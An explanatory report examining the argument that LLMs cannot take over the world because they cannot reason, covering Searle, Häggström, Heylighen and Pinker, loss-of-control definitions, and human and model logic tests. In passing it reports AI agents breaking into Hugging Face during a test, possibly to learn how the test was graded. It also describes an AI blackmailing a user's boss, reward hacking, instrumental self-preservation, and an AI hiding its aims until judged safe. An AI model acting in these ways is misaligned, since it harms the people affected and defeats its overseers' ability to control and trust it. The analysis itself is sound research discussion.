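# Whether taking over the world requires logical thinking, and whether language models can think logically

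## The argument and the background it needs

Large language models (LLMs) are the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some researchers warn that these systems, or later ones that grow out of them, could take control of the world away from human beings. A common reply is that they could not, because taking over the world requires thinking and LLMs cannot think. Written out, the reply has three lines:

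1. A system must be able to think or reason logically in order to take over the world (the necessity premise).
2. LLMs cannot think or reason logically (the inability premise).
3. Therefore LLMs cannot take over the world.

The argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. Suppose an LLM did take over. The necessity premise implies that it could reason logically, and the inability premise implies that it could not, which is a contradiction. A critic therefore has to reject one of the premises or show that a word changes meaning between them.

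Such a change of meaning is easy to miss. Suppose a defender supports the necessity premise by saying that a takeover would need long-range planning, and the inability premise by saying that LLMs have no inner experience. Both observations may be correct, but they don't combine into an argument unless planning requires inner experience, which the defender has not shown. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), noted that "reason" and "plan" are vague enough to draw any debate about machine intelligence into very old philosophical disputes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Hiltzik (2026) quotes in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, counts "thinking" and "reasoning" among the misleading metaphors of her field. She objects to people applying the words too freely to machines, but people who deny that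 LLMs really reason are using the same unclear words, so they also need to say what would count as reasoning.

Refuting a premise would remove this argument's support for the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true for another reason, for instance because people keep the systems well contained.

### Who argues this way, and the dispute of 2026

In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, the computer scientist Walid Saba gives perhaps the fullest short version of the argument, based on the claim that a planner must know when each of its steps has succeeded. The philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to give a machine a mind, made an older, related argument. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith extend the conclusion to every machine.

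The question became front-page news when Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, which *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) dates to September 8, 2026. Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. The post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the case in a 2014 book, as the science writer Philip Ball points out in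 *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Ball suspects that Coxon's posts set off such a reaction because there was already a wider unease about AI.

Many sceptics answered, and several did not use the argument above. Franzen expects that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, which assumes that machines can think rather well. Hiltzik and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun blame the year's incidents on the human operators. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun calls such failures "totally preventable". Accepting or rejecting these replies does not commit a person to a view on whether LLMs can reason.

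### From predicting text to acting

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. The probability that the model gives to a whole text is the product of the separate predictions:

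P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to raise this probability for text from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips.

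A good language model gives "mammal" a high probability as the next word of "All whales are mammals and Moby is a whale, so Moby is a". The network might do so because its weights store many similar sentences, or because it computes something that follows the form of the inference, and pre-training rewards both equally. So the common remark that an LLM "only predicts the next word" describes the task without explaining how the network performs it well.

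Later training also changes the task. Developers fine-tune the network on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score sometimes reflects human preferences, but in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code runs. A model trained heavily on such checks still emits one token at a time, but its weights have been shaped partly by whether its outputs were correct, and not only by how closely they resembled what people write.

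Reasoning models are LLMs that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without a chain of thought on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without one answered "sugar cube" at once and then interpreted each clue to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model went through the clues, proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, noted that height and drowning have little to do with pencils or candles, and settled on the coffee bean. Its written steps look like elimination of alternatives, but the transcript alone cannot show whether they actually produced the answer.

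An agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop, acting, receiving the results and acting again. Suppose a user asks for a program that averages a list of numbers. The model writes the code, and the surrounding software, called scaffolding, runs a test. The test fails on an empty list because the code divides by zero. The scaffolding adds the error message to the model's input, and the model writes a new version that first checks whether the list is empty. The test passes and the loop ends. At each turn the network only produced more tokens, but some of them were commands that a computer carried out.

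This arrangement has made much of the older scepticism out of date. In 2023 Smith wrote that LLMs only talk, and only when a human prompts them, and he listed breaking into a banking system among the things they could not do. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, an AI platform, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and LeCun concluded that the agents did what people had asked of them inside a badly built enclosure. Those points matter for deciding who was at fault, but the agents still did more than talk. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who calls the extinction scenarios nonsense, also distinguishes agents from chatbots, which he compares to a dog that barks but cannot bite (interview with Claire Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*).

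Agents also complicate the inability premise, because it is unclear whether "LLM" means the network alone or the network with its tools, memory and checking programs. A network may fail at long multiplication on its own but succeed when it can call a calculator. An argument about the network alone therefore does not automatically apply to the whole system, which any takeover attempt would presumably involve.

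### What counts as a takeover

In this report, a takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future that humans cannot take back. The policy literature mostly uses the term "loss of control" instead, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found still lacked a common, clear definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Both definitions are wider than takeover, since they would also cover a model that copied itself onto hidden servers and then sat idle without governing anything.

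Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish two routes to loss of control. On the active route, AI systems resist oversight and seek power. On the passive route, people delegate one important decision after another, out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Uuk and colleagues study only the active route. The definition of takeover covers both routes if people end up unable to reverse the handover. However, the necessity premise seems more plausible for a system that has to outwit its opponents than for one that people give power to.

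Takeover is different from several other disasters. An engineered pandemic or a permanent collapse of power grids might leave neither humans nor machines in control. Much of the 2026 dispute was about extinction, which overlaps with takeover, but AI systems could rule over living people, and people could die out in a catastrophe that no AI system directed. Even a sound argument that LLMs cannot take over would not rule out that kind of extinction.

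Harm by people who use AI is also different from a takeover by AI. Franzen mainly fears humans who turn AI on other humans. A dictator who held power with the help of obedient AI would be an example, since a human would still be in charge. Whether an event counts as an AI takeover depends on who holds control at the end, not on who started it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that loss of control could follow from a deliberate human decision to release highly autonomous systems. If such systems then gained lasting control, it would be a takeover, whatever the people who released them intended.

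Lesser accidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, fall short because people can recover from them. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treats the break-in as typical of the near future, in which he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

### Three conclusions under one sentence

"LLMs cannot take over the world" can be a claim about today's models, about any LLM, present or future, or, when speakers switch from "LLM" to "AI", about any machine. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues mainly about today's models. He reviews the record from 2023 to 2025 and finds that they lack the properties a catastrophe would require. Newport goes further, holding that enlarging LLMs will not produce superintelligence, but he also insists that AI and LLMs are different things. Smith was confident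 that LLMs would not kill everyone but allowed that some other, more general AI might. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that no machine could take over the world.

Each version of the inability premise needs different evidence. Tests can establish what present models fail to do. A claim about all future LLMs needs a reason, based on how LLMs work or learn, why no amount of further training could help. A claim about all machines needs a reason that applies to all computation. If today's models fail at a kind of reasoning, that shows little about their successors, but a single LLM that reasons logically refutes the premise for both LLMs in general and machines in general.

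Jacob Coxon considers AI safe for people to use today but fears what it may become, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. Errors made by current chatbots therefore do not contradict him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, likewise judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and they state that it sets no limit on what more capable systems might do.

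### Four senses of "thinking"

The two premises can be about at least four abilities. Thinking may mean having a mind, with understanding or conscious experience. It may mean reasoning logically, which is drawing conclusions that follow from what is given. It may mean planning, which is choosing steps towards a goal, checking whether each has worked and changing course if it has not. Or the complaint may be about reliability. Critics who make this complaint accept that a model sometimes gets things right, but doubt that it could do so often enough to complete a long and hostile project.

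A system or person can have one of these abilities without another. A chess program looks many moves ahead, but few people think it has a mind. A careful mathematician reasons logically and can still make a mistake in a long proof. The meaning of "thinking" also affects which premise is harder to defend. If it means having a mind, many people will accept the inability premise without much argument, but a defender of the necessity premise must explain why a system would need experience or understanding to seize power. If it means staying reliable over thousands of steps while people try to stop the system, the necessity premise seems much easier to defend. The inability premise then has to be tested by measurement, and the result may change from one year's models to the next.

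## Whether a system without a mind can be dangerous

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books*, John Searle defended a version of the necessity premise in which "thinking" means having a mind. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so nobody needs to fear that they will rise up and kill people by themselves. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) quotes this passage in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* and replies that Searle is mistaken, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour.

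### Searle's argument

Searle's reasoning has four steps:

1. The danger in question is a maliciously motivated machine that sets out on its own to destroy humanity.
2. For that danger to exist, the malicious motivation must be real.
3. Motivation can be real only in something conscious.
4. Computers are not conscious, however well they behave.

Together these claims imply that the danger does not exist. Searle supports the claim that computers are not conscious with a thought experiment from 1980, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shape, copies out others as the rules direct, and passes them back. The people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the conversation. A computer also handles symbols by their shape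 alone, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough to produce understanding or a conscious mind.

Philosophers still argue about whether Searle's Chinese room thought experiment succeeds, but the case against his conclusion about danger does not depend on the answer. In the thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules, and his answers must be as good as a native speaker's. If someone passed in a request for a plan to rob the bank across the street, he would return a competent plan, and a robber could use it even though the man did not understand it. The Chinese room may therefore show that a program lacks understanding, but it gives no reason to expect the program to be less capable.

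Searle allowed that appropriate behaviour is enough for flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess. He also accepted that an unconscious machine could pick out human beings and kill them, since he found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious programmer had set to kill every human in sight. But he denied that a machine without consciousness could start such a project from a motive of its own. He wrote of such a motive, "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real."

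In this argument, a "real" desire could mean one that someone feels, or one that exists inside a system and steers what the system does. It is plausible that only conscious beings feel desires. But people whom a machine might harm have reason to care about the desires that steer it, and Searle gives no argument that those require consciousness.

### Desires that nobody feels

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about the risks of new technology, develops this reply in detail in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He does not find the Chinese room convincing, but he accepts it for the sake of argument and tries to show that Searle's conclusion still fails.

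Häggström starts from Searle's admission that a program running on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. If Searle is right about consciousness, the program would feel nothing. But to match the person's behaviour, it must contain computational structures that play the role of the person's beliefs and desires. Häggström calls these structures z-beliefs and z-desires, where "z" stands for "zombie", the philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a person but has no experience. A more neutral term is functional states, which are inner states that play the role of a belief or desire in producing behaviour, whether or not the system experiences anything.

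People form new beliefs and desires all the time. A woman might come to want Manchester United to win the league, and she could also come to want humanity wiped out. Her duplicate could then form the matching functional state, a z-desire to wipe out humanity, and would act on it as she would. Häggström argues that Searle must either accept this or withdraw his admission that such a duplicate is possible.

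Häggström uses chess programs as an example for readers who find a computerised brain too speculative. Such a program calculates several moves ahead and scores the resulting position with a formula called an evaluation function. It tunes the formula's adjustable parameters by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that seem to win.

Suppose, to simplify his example, that one parameter, w, is a bonus for having both rooks on the c-file (the third column of the board) when the pawns stand in a certain pattern. The program is comparing a move that leads to an ordinary position, worth 0.2, with one that leads to doubled rooks, worth 0 + w. At first w is 0, so the program chooses the ordinary position. If self-play then raises w to 0.4, it chooses the doubled rooks, and it will keep moving its rooks to the c-file whenever the pawns allow it, though no programmer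 told it to. In Häggström's vocabulary, the program has a z-desire to win and has formed from it a z-desire to double its rooks. Whether it really wants its rooks there makes no difference to how well it plays.

Häggström then applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose builders told it to produce as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people will try to stop it and forms a new aim, to get rid of them. If a chess program can form an aim that nobody gave it, Häggström sees no reason why a far more capable machine could not.

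The example of a duplicate human brain shows only that Searle's argument fails for machines in principle, because nobody has built such a duplicate and an LLM is not one. Chess programs exist, but they can only choose between legal chess moves, and their programmers gave them the final aim of winning. They show that a system can acquire functional desires without instruction and without (on Searle's view) a mind, but not that any system has the knowledge and skill to act on a desire to remove humanity.

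A defender of Searle could reply that consciousness is what makes a creature good at planning. Saba argues along these lines when he says that a planner needs beliefs, desires and intentions. This possibility is hard to rule out. Rob Bensinger, in a reply to Searle published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, concedes that human-level planning might require something like human consciousness (MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*). But this would not save Searle's argument, because he allowed that an unconscious program could match everything a brain does outwardly. It would not be very reassuring either. If good planning did require consciousness, a machine that planned well would be conscious. Whether or not the machine was conscious, people could learn how dangerous it was by testing how well it planned.

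### Decisions without malice

Searle's description of the danger is also open to challenge, since the researchers he was answering did not predict malice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, dismissed the idea of "spooky emergent consciousness" and wrote that what matters is whether a machine can make high-quality decisions. By quality he means expected utility. A utility function, U, gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a decision-maker weights those numbers by how probable each outcome is:

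Expected utility of an action = P(outcome 1, given the action) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2, given the action) × U(outcome 2) + …

The best decision is the action with the highest total utility. The calculation doesn't refer to experience, and it includes hatred of humans only if someone puts it there. Russell sees two problems. First, the utility function may not match what people value, which is very hard to write down. Second, a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

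Russell adds a mathematical reason why small omissions can matter. When the objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose software runs a factory with the sole objective of maximising output. It can take up to 100 units of water from a river, and each unit raises output slightly. A town downstream needs 40 units, but the objective does not include the town. Output is highest when the software takes all 100 units, which leaves the town with none. A better objective would fix this case, but Russell worries that people will leave something out, and that more capable systems will find more ways to exploit the omission.

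Bostrom took care not to assume that a superintelligent machine would have a mind. He described his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he also declined to assume that such a machine would have "true intentionality", the capacity of thoughts to be about things. He believed a machine could have it but thought the question made no difference to his book. MIRI's reply points out that Searle's review mentions neither passage. More recent warnings don't assume a mind either. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says his argument needs only the claim that AI models keep getting more intelligent and will at some point surpass humans.

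Searle denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played chess, because he thought a player has to be conscious of playing. Bensinger asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a human chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue is about to crush the loser. A person in that position would care which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and would care very little whether it meets the definition of a chess player. Bensinger also cites a real case from 2012, when faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. The software had no malice, but it also had no plan, and the losses ended within the hour, so the case shows only that large-scale harm does not require malice.

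Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, compare AI to a submarine and a robot arm in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A submarine moves through water without swimming as a human does, and a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs. They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and they guess that a superintelligence would do both without consciousness, though they say their case doesn't depend on this guess. The comparisons are good illustrations, but they don't prove that large-scale planning can be done without consciousness. Better evidence is that machines already do many tasks that people used to do by conscious thought.

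Consciousness might even make a machine safer. In *Nature* in 2016, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies noted that people refrain from cruelty partly because they feel what their victims feel, and he raised the possibility that a conscious AI would care more about people than an unconscious one. If so, the lack of consciousness that Searle found reassuring would be a reason for concern, because a machine without experience would lack one of the things that restrain people. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), Rufin VanRullen argues that people conflate the two subjects because they commonly confuse consciousness with intelligence.

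### Whether a machine has goals of its own

These replies do not refute the part of Searle's claim that says computers would not set out *on their own* to destroy humanity, since both the chess program and the paperclip machine got their final goals from people. Perhaps a system without a mind, or without a life to protect, has nothing to give it other goals.

In *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) bases this view on biology. A living thing is autopoietic, or self-producing, which means it has to keep obtaining energy, repairing damage and countering threats, or it dies. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, and feelings evolved to register the difference. Today's AI systems do not maintain themselves this way, so Heylighen infers that they are not sentient and that people are wrong to worry about AI rights or an AI rebellion.

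Heylighen develops the argument in a longer paper from August, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that natural selection produced animals that compete for resources, and that this competition led to the drive for dominance that explains many wars and coups. Developers and users, however, select AI for usefulness, which favours systems that please people. If the power to a data centre failed, Heylighen writes, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore the power. He calls LLMs allotelic, meaning that their goals come from someone else.

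Heylighen thinks that LLMs will not try to take over, but his argument does not support the inability premise. He credits LLMs with remarkable intelligence and denies only that a humanlike ability to reason comes with a humanlike desire for power.

Heylighen also has to account for instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help with a goal it already has. In his own example, an AI helping a user who is about to lose his job might look for incriminating material on the user's boss and use it for blackmail. The goal comes from the user, as Heylighen's theory requires, but the AI still does something the user didn't ask for. Heylighen expects developers to prevent obvious cases with safety training, though he grants that people can sometimes get around it.

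Heylighen has another answer for the extreme cases. An LLM continues a text with steps that are plausible given what people have written, rather than searching every possible route to a goal for the most efficient one. Human writing is full of human values, so an LLM that designed a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material. This is a serious point about models trained mainly to predict text, and it may explain why chatbots have so much common sense about what people want. It is less convincing for models that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning on automatic checks, because that training rewards whatever steps lead to a high score, including steps that no human author would have suggested. Heylighen describes the resulting problem, reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that raises its score without doing what its designers wanted.

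He also argues that a machine which tried to maximise a single quantity would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with about 30 options at each of 60 turns allows 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves, and the real world is far more complicated than chess. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider termites, sunspots and concrete rot as well as people. He is right that no computer could examine all this. But chess programs beat every human player without examining every sequence, and people have seized power without first listing every obstacle. The calculation does rule out perfect planning, but a takeover would only require planning good enough to beat the opposition.

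Heylighen reasonably objects that some writers take instrumental goals too far. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects that supporters have never defined the thesis clearly and that, on the best reading, it predicts the behaviour of AI poorly. The blackmail example shows that a borrowed goal can lead to a harmful step, but the stronger claim that borrowed goals usually lead to a bid for control of the world needs separate evidence.

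The psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In his essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), he renews the scepticism about AI doom that he expressed in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. His argument about goals is an old one. MIRI quotes him as writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that human despots owe their ambitions to natural selection in one species of primate. In remarks reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls it a fallacy to think that intelligence implies a will to power.

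Pinker is correct that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. But this conflicts with Heylighen's claim that intelligence and values cannot be separated, so their arguments cannot be combined. It also leaves Pinker without a reply to scenarios in which an AI seeks domination only as a means. His November essay begins with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone because it "finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment". An AI could reach that conclusion without any desire for power if people stood in the way of another goal.

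Pinker's second argument does apply here. He says that a system that pursued paperclips and ignored every other human concern would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge. By his own distinction, however, a system could accurately predict what people want without having the same goals. The AI in the scenario he quotes also waits until people believe they have made it safe. His argument therefore depends on whether developers' tests can distinguish a system that shares their aims from one that only appears to.

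The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes a different objection that is easily mistaken for Searle's. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People who take the intentional stance predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, while those who take the design stance look at what its makers built it to do. Salvaggio often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but his radical intentionalists are people in the AI industry who accept no other kind of explanation. He thinks this suits the companies because it shifts the blame for a model's actions from the firm that designed it to the model.

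A system without intentions may still be dangerous. Salvaggio says that a machine whose text opens applications or runs code has acted in the world "whether it has intent or not". His main subject is accountability, and he makes a good case on it. Coxon believes the models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how the test would be graded. Salvaggio, who discusses the same break-in, would rather ask which commercial pressures shaped such a model. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's choices may have produced a system that pursued high marks, and the system may then have pursued them in a way that nobody at OpenAI chose. Holding OpenAI responsible for its choices would not make the system's behavior less dangerous.

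Salvaggio and Heylighen both trace a model's aims back to people, and this part of the objection still stands. It is a claim about where goals come from, and its truth doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. If engineers could make a paperclip machine conscious without changing anything it did, it would be exactly as dangerous as before. Changing what its training rewarded could make it much more or less dangerous, even if it stayed unconscious. Heylighen's own conclusion also depends on what shapes a system's behaviour rather than on whether it is conscious. He warns that if people let AI agents copy themselves with variations, selection could favour the agents that spread best, and these might come to compete with humans for electricity. Such agents would have goals of their own, in the sense he cares about, and they could acquire them before anyone had settled whether they had minds.

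## What logical reasoning is, and how well people do it

If "thinking" means reasoning logically rather than having a mind, both premises become easier to test, as long as it is clear what logical reasoning is. Definitions usually start with validity, which, as defined earlier, means that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Deduction is drawing conclusions that follow in this way. "All metals conduct electricity; tin is a metal; so tin conducts electricity" is a valid syllogism, a short argument with two premises and a conclusion. "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; so whales can fly" is also valid. Its first premise is false, but if it were true, the conclusion would have to be true.

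### Logic and changing one's mind

In *Logic and Reasoning*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) distinguished reasoning from logic. Logic is about which statements follow from which. Reasoning, as he used the word, is a procedure for revising one's beliefs, and it involves dropping old beliefs as well as adding new ones. He thought it was a mistake to equate reasoning with constructing valid arguments.

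Modus ponens is the rule that q follows from p together with "if p then q". Evans, in *Deductive Reasoning*, calls it very useful because it lets people hold beliefs that apply only when some condition is met. Suppose a woman believes that a shop's lights are on if the shop is open, and that the shop is open because it is Tuesday. It follows that the lights are on. If she then walks past and sees that the windows are dark, her beliefs cannot all be true, but modus ponens doesn't settle which one she should give up. The shop may have closed for a holiday, or the power may have failed. Deciding between these explanations is reasoning in Harman's sense.

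Harman had other reasons for separating the two. A person who accepted every consequence of her beliefs would fill her memory with trivia. She would also believe improbable things, because many likely beliefs can jointly imply an unlikely one. If she is 99 percent sure of each of 100 unrelated beliefs, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. Harman also thought it could be sensible to live with a known contradiction when there isn't time to resolve it. He was unsure whether logic has any special role in reasoning, though he felt, "perhaps irrationally", that it must.

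The claim that LLMs cannot reason logically could mean that they are bad at telling what follows from what, or that they are bad at revising a view when new facts arrive. A system trying to seize power would constantly need to revise its views, and it could get a perfect score on logic exercises and still be bad at this.

### Why stating rules is not enough

One might think that a system reasons logically if it contains the rules of logic and consults them. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue from 1895, shows why this cannot be the whole story. Achilles writes three statements in his notebook, which amount to this:

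- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z. Achilles replies that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down too, as D. Each time Achilles states the rule that should compel the conclusion, the rule becomes another premise. Months later he has written down a thousand and one premises, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

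Harman drew the lesson that accepting the premises is never enough to reach a conclusion, because the reasoner also needs a disposition to draw it. Calling the extra statement a rule of inference does not help, since the Tortoise could accept the rule in words and still not act on it.

An LLM computes its next token without looking up a rule of logic, but this doesn't prove, as some people think, that it isn't following one. Every reasoner has to make some inferences without consulting a further rule, including a person who infers that the lights are on. On the other hand, an LLM that recites modus ponens perfectly might, like the Tortoise, be unable to use it. To find out, one has to look at how it handles actual cases.

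### Three tests that people mix up

Disputes about whether a system reasons logically tend to involve three tests. A system passes the result test if it reaches valid conclusions that were not already available. A correct proof of an open conjecture would pass, but a recited proof or a wrong answer would not. A system passes the robustness test if it still succeeds when a problem's wording, content or size changes but its logic stays the same. A solver would fail if its accuracy on a seating puzzle collapsed after someone renamed the guests or added three more. A system passes the process test if it actually produces its answer through intermediate steps that follow from one another. A solver that settled on the answer first and added the steps afterwards would fail, even if every step were correct.

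A pocket calculator passes all three tests within a small domain. Given 48,271 × 9,356, it returns 451,623,476, which follows from the rules of arithmetic and which quite possibly nobody had worked out before. It is equally reliable with any other numbers that fit its display, and its circuits get the answer by steps that depend on one another. But it can't handle problems stated in words or numbers that are too long. Such a narrow ability isn't enough to take over the world, which must also require the ability to reason about a great many subjects.

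A chess program passes the result test when it finds a forced checkmate in a position that no one has seen before. Changing how the pieces look makes no difference, but most programs would fail on a larger board. The program also passes the process test when it finds a forced mate, because its move comes from a search that has examined every defence. In most positions, however, it cannot search to the end of the game, so it relies on an estimated score, and its move is a well-informed guess rather than a deduction.

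Suppose a student has memorised twenty proofs for an exam. If the examiner sets one of them, the student writes out a valid proof and gets full marks, and a marker who sees only the script cannot tell that it was memorised. If the examiner relabels the triangle or asks for a slightly different theorem, the student cannot prove it. The student fails the result test because the conclusion was already in the textbook, and fails the process test because the steps, though they follow from one another, came from memory.

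Many sceptics suspect that LLMs are like this student. They often cite failures on reworded problems, which are evidence from the robustness test, while their opponents cite new mathematical results, which are evidence from the result test. Both sides can have their facts right, because a system, like a person, can make a real discovery and still get a problem wrong when the names in it are changed.

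### How people do on logic problems

The best-known demonstration is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and they know that behind every letter is a number and behind every number is a letter. The experimenter claims that any card with a vowel also has an even number, and asks which cards people must turn over to check this.

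The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule doesn't say that consonants cannot have even numbers. Five of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right, according to the study *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. 46 percent chose A and 4, and 33 percent chose A alone. *The Brain Structure and Intrinsic Characters of Falsification Thinking* reports that later studies have kept finding success rates of about 10 percent or less. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) analysed hundreds of experiments and found the same tendency to overlook a card that could falsify the rule.

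People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. Suppose the cards stand for drinkers, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logical structure is unchanged. *A cheater-detection module?* makes the strong claim that people usually fail when the rule describes how things are and succeed when it is about what someone must do. Psychologists disagree about the reason. Some have proposed an evolved ability to catch cheats, which that paper disputes. Several seemingly plausible everyday rules have also failed to help at all.

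Syllogisms have a similar problem, called belief bias. Compare two arguments:

- Every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- Every student reads, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid because the readers in the second premise might all be non-students. But people often accept the argument about essays and are much less likely to accept the one about professors. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and his colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90 percent of the time when the conclusion was believable.

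Harman's distinction makes this look less foolish. Someone deciding what to believe has good reason to look harder at an argument for an absurd conclusion. But the participants had to judge whether the conclusion followed, which doesn't depend on how plausible it is. Most people fail the robustness test on both kinds of problem.

### People and models on the same problems

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same new problems to people and to LLMs. The first version of the paper appeared in 2022, and the main models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now outdated. They recruited 625 people online, each of whom answered one question of each of three types. They later recruited another 360 and offered them a bonus for solving the Wason problem.

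In the easiest type of problem, participants completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Both people and models did well, and the researchers detected no significant effect of believability on accuracy. On syllogisms, believable conclusions misled both. On the Wason task, participants had to choose exactly two cards. There were six possible pairs, so a guesser had a 17 percent chance of being right. People did not score significantly above chance overall. Only the slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance, and only on realistic rules. The larger models generally did better than the people, and two of them beat chance even on arbitrary rules.

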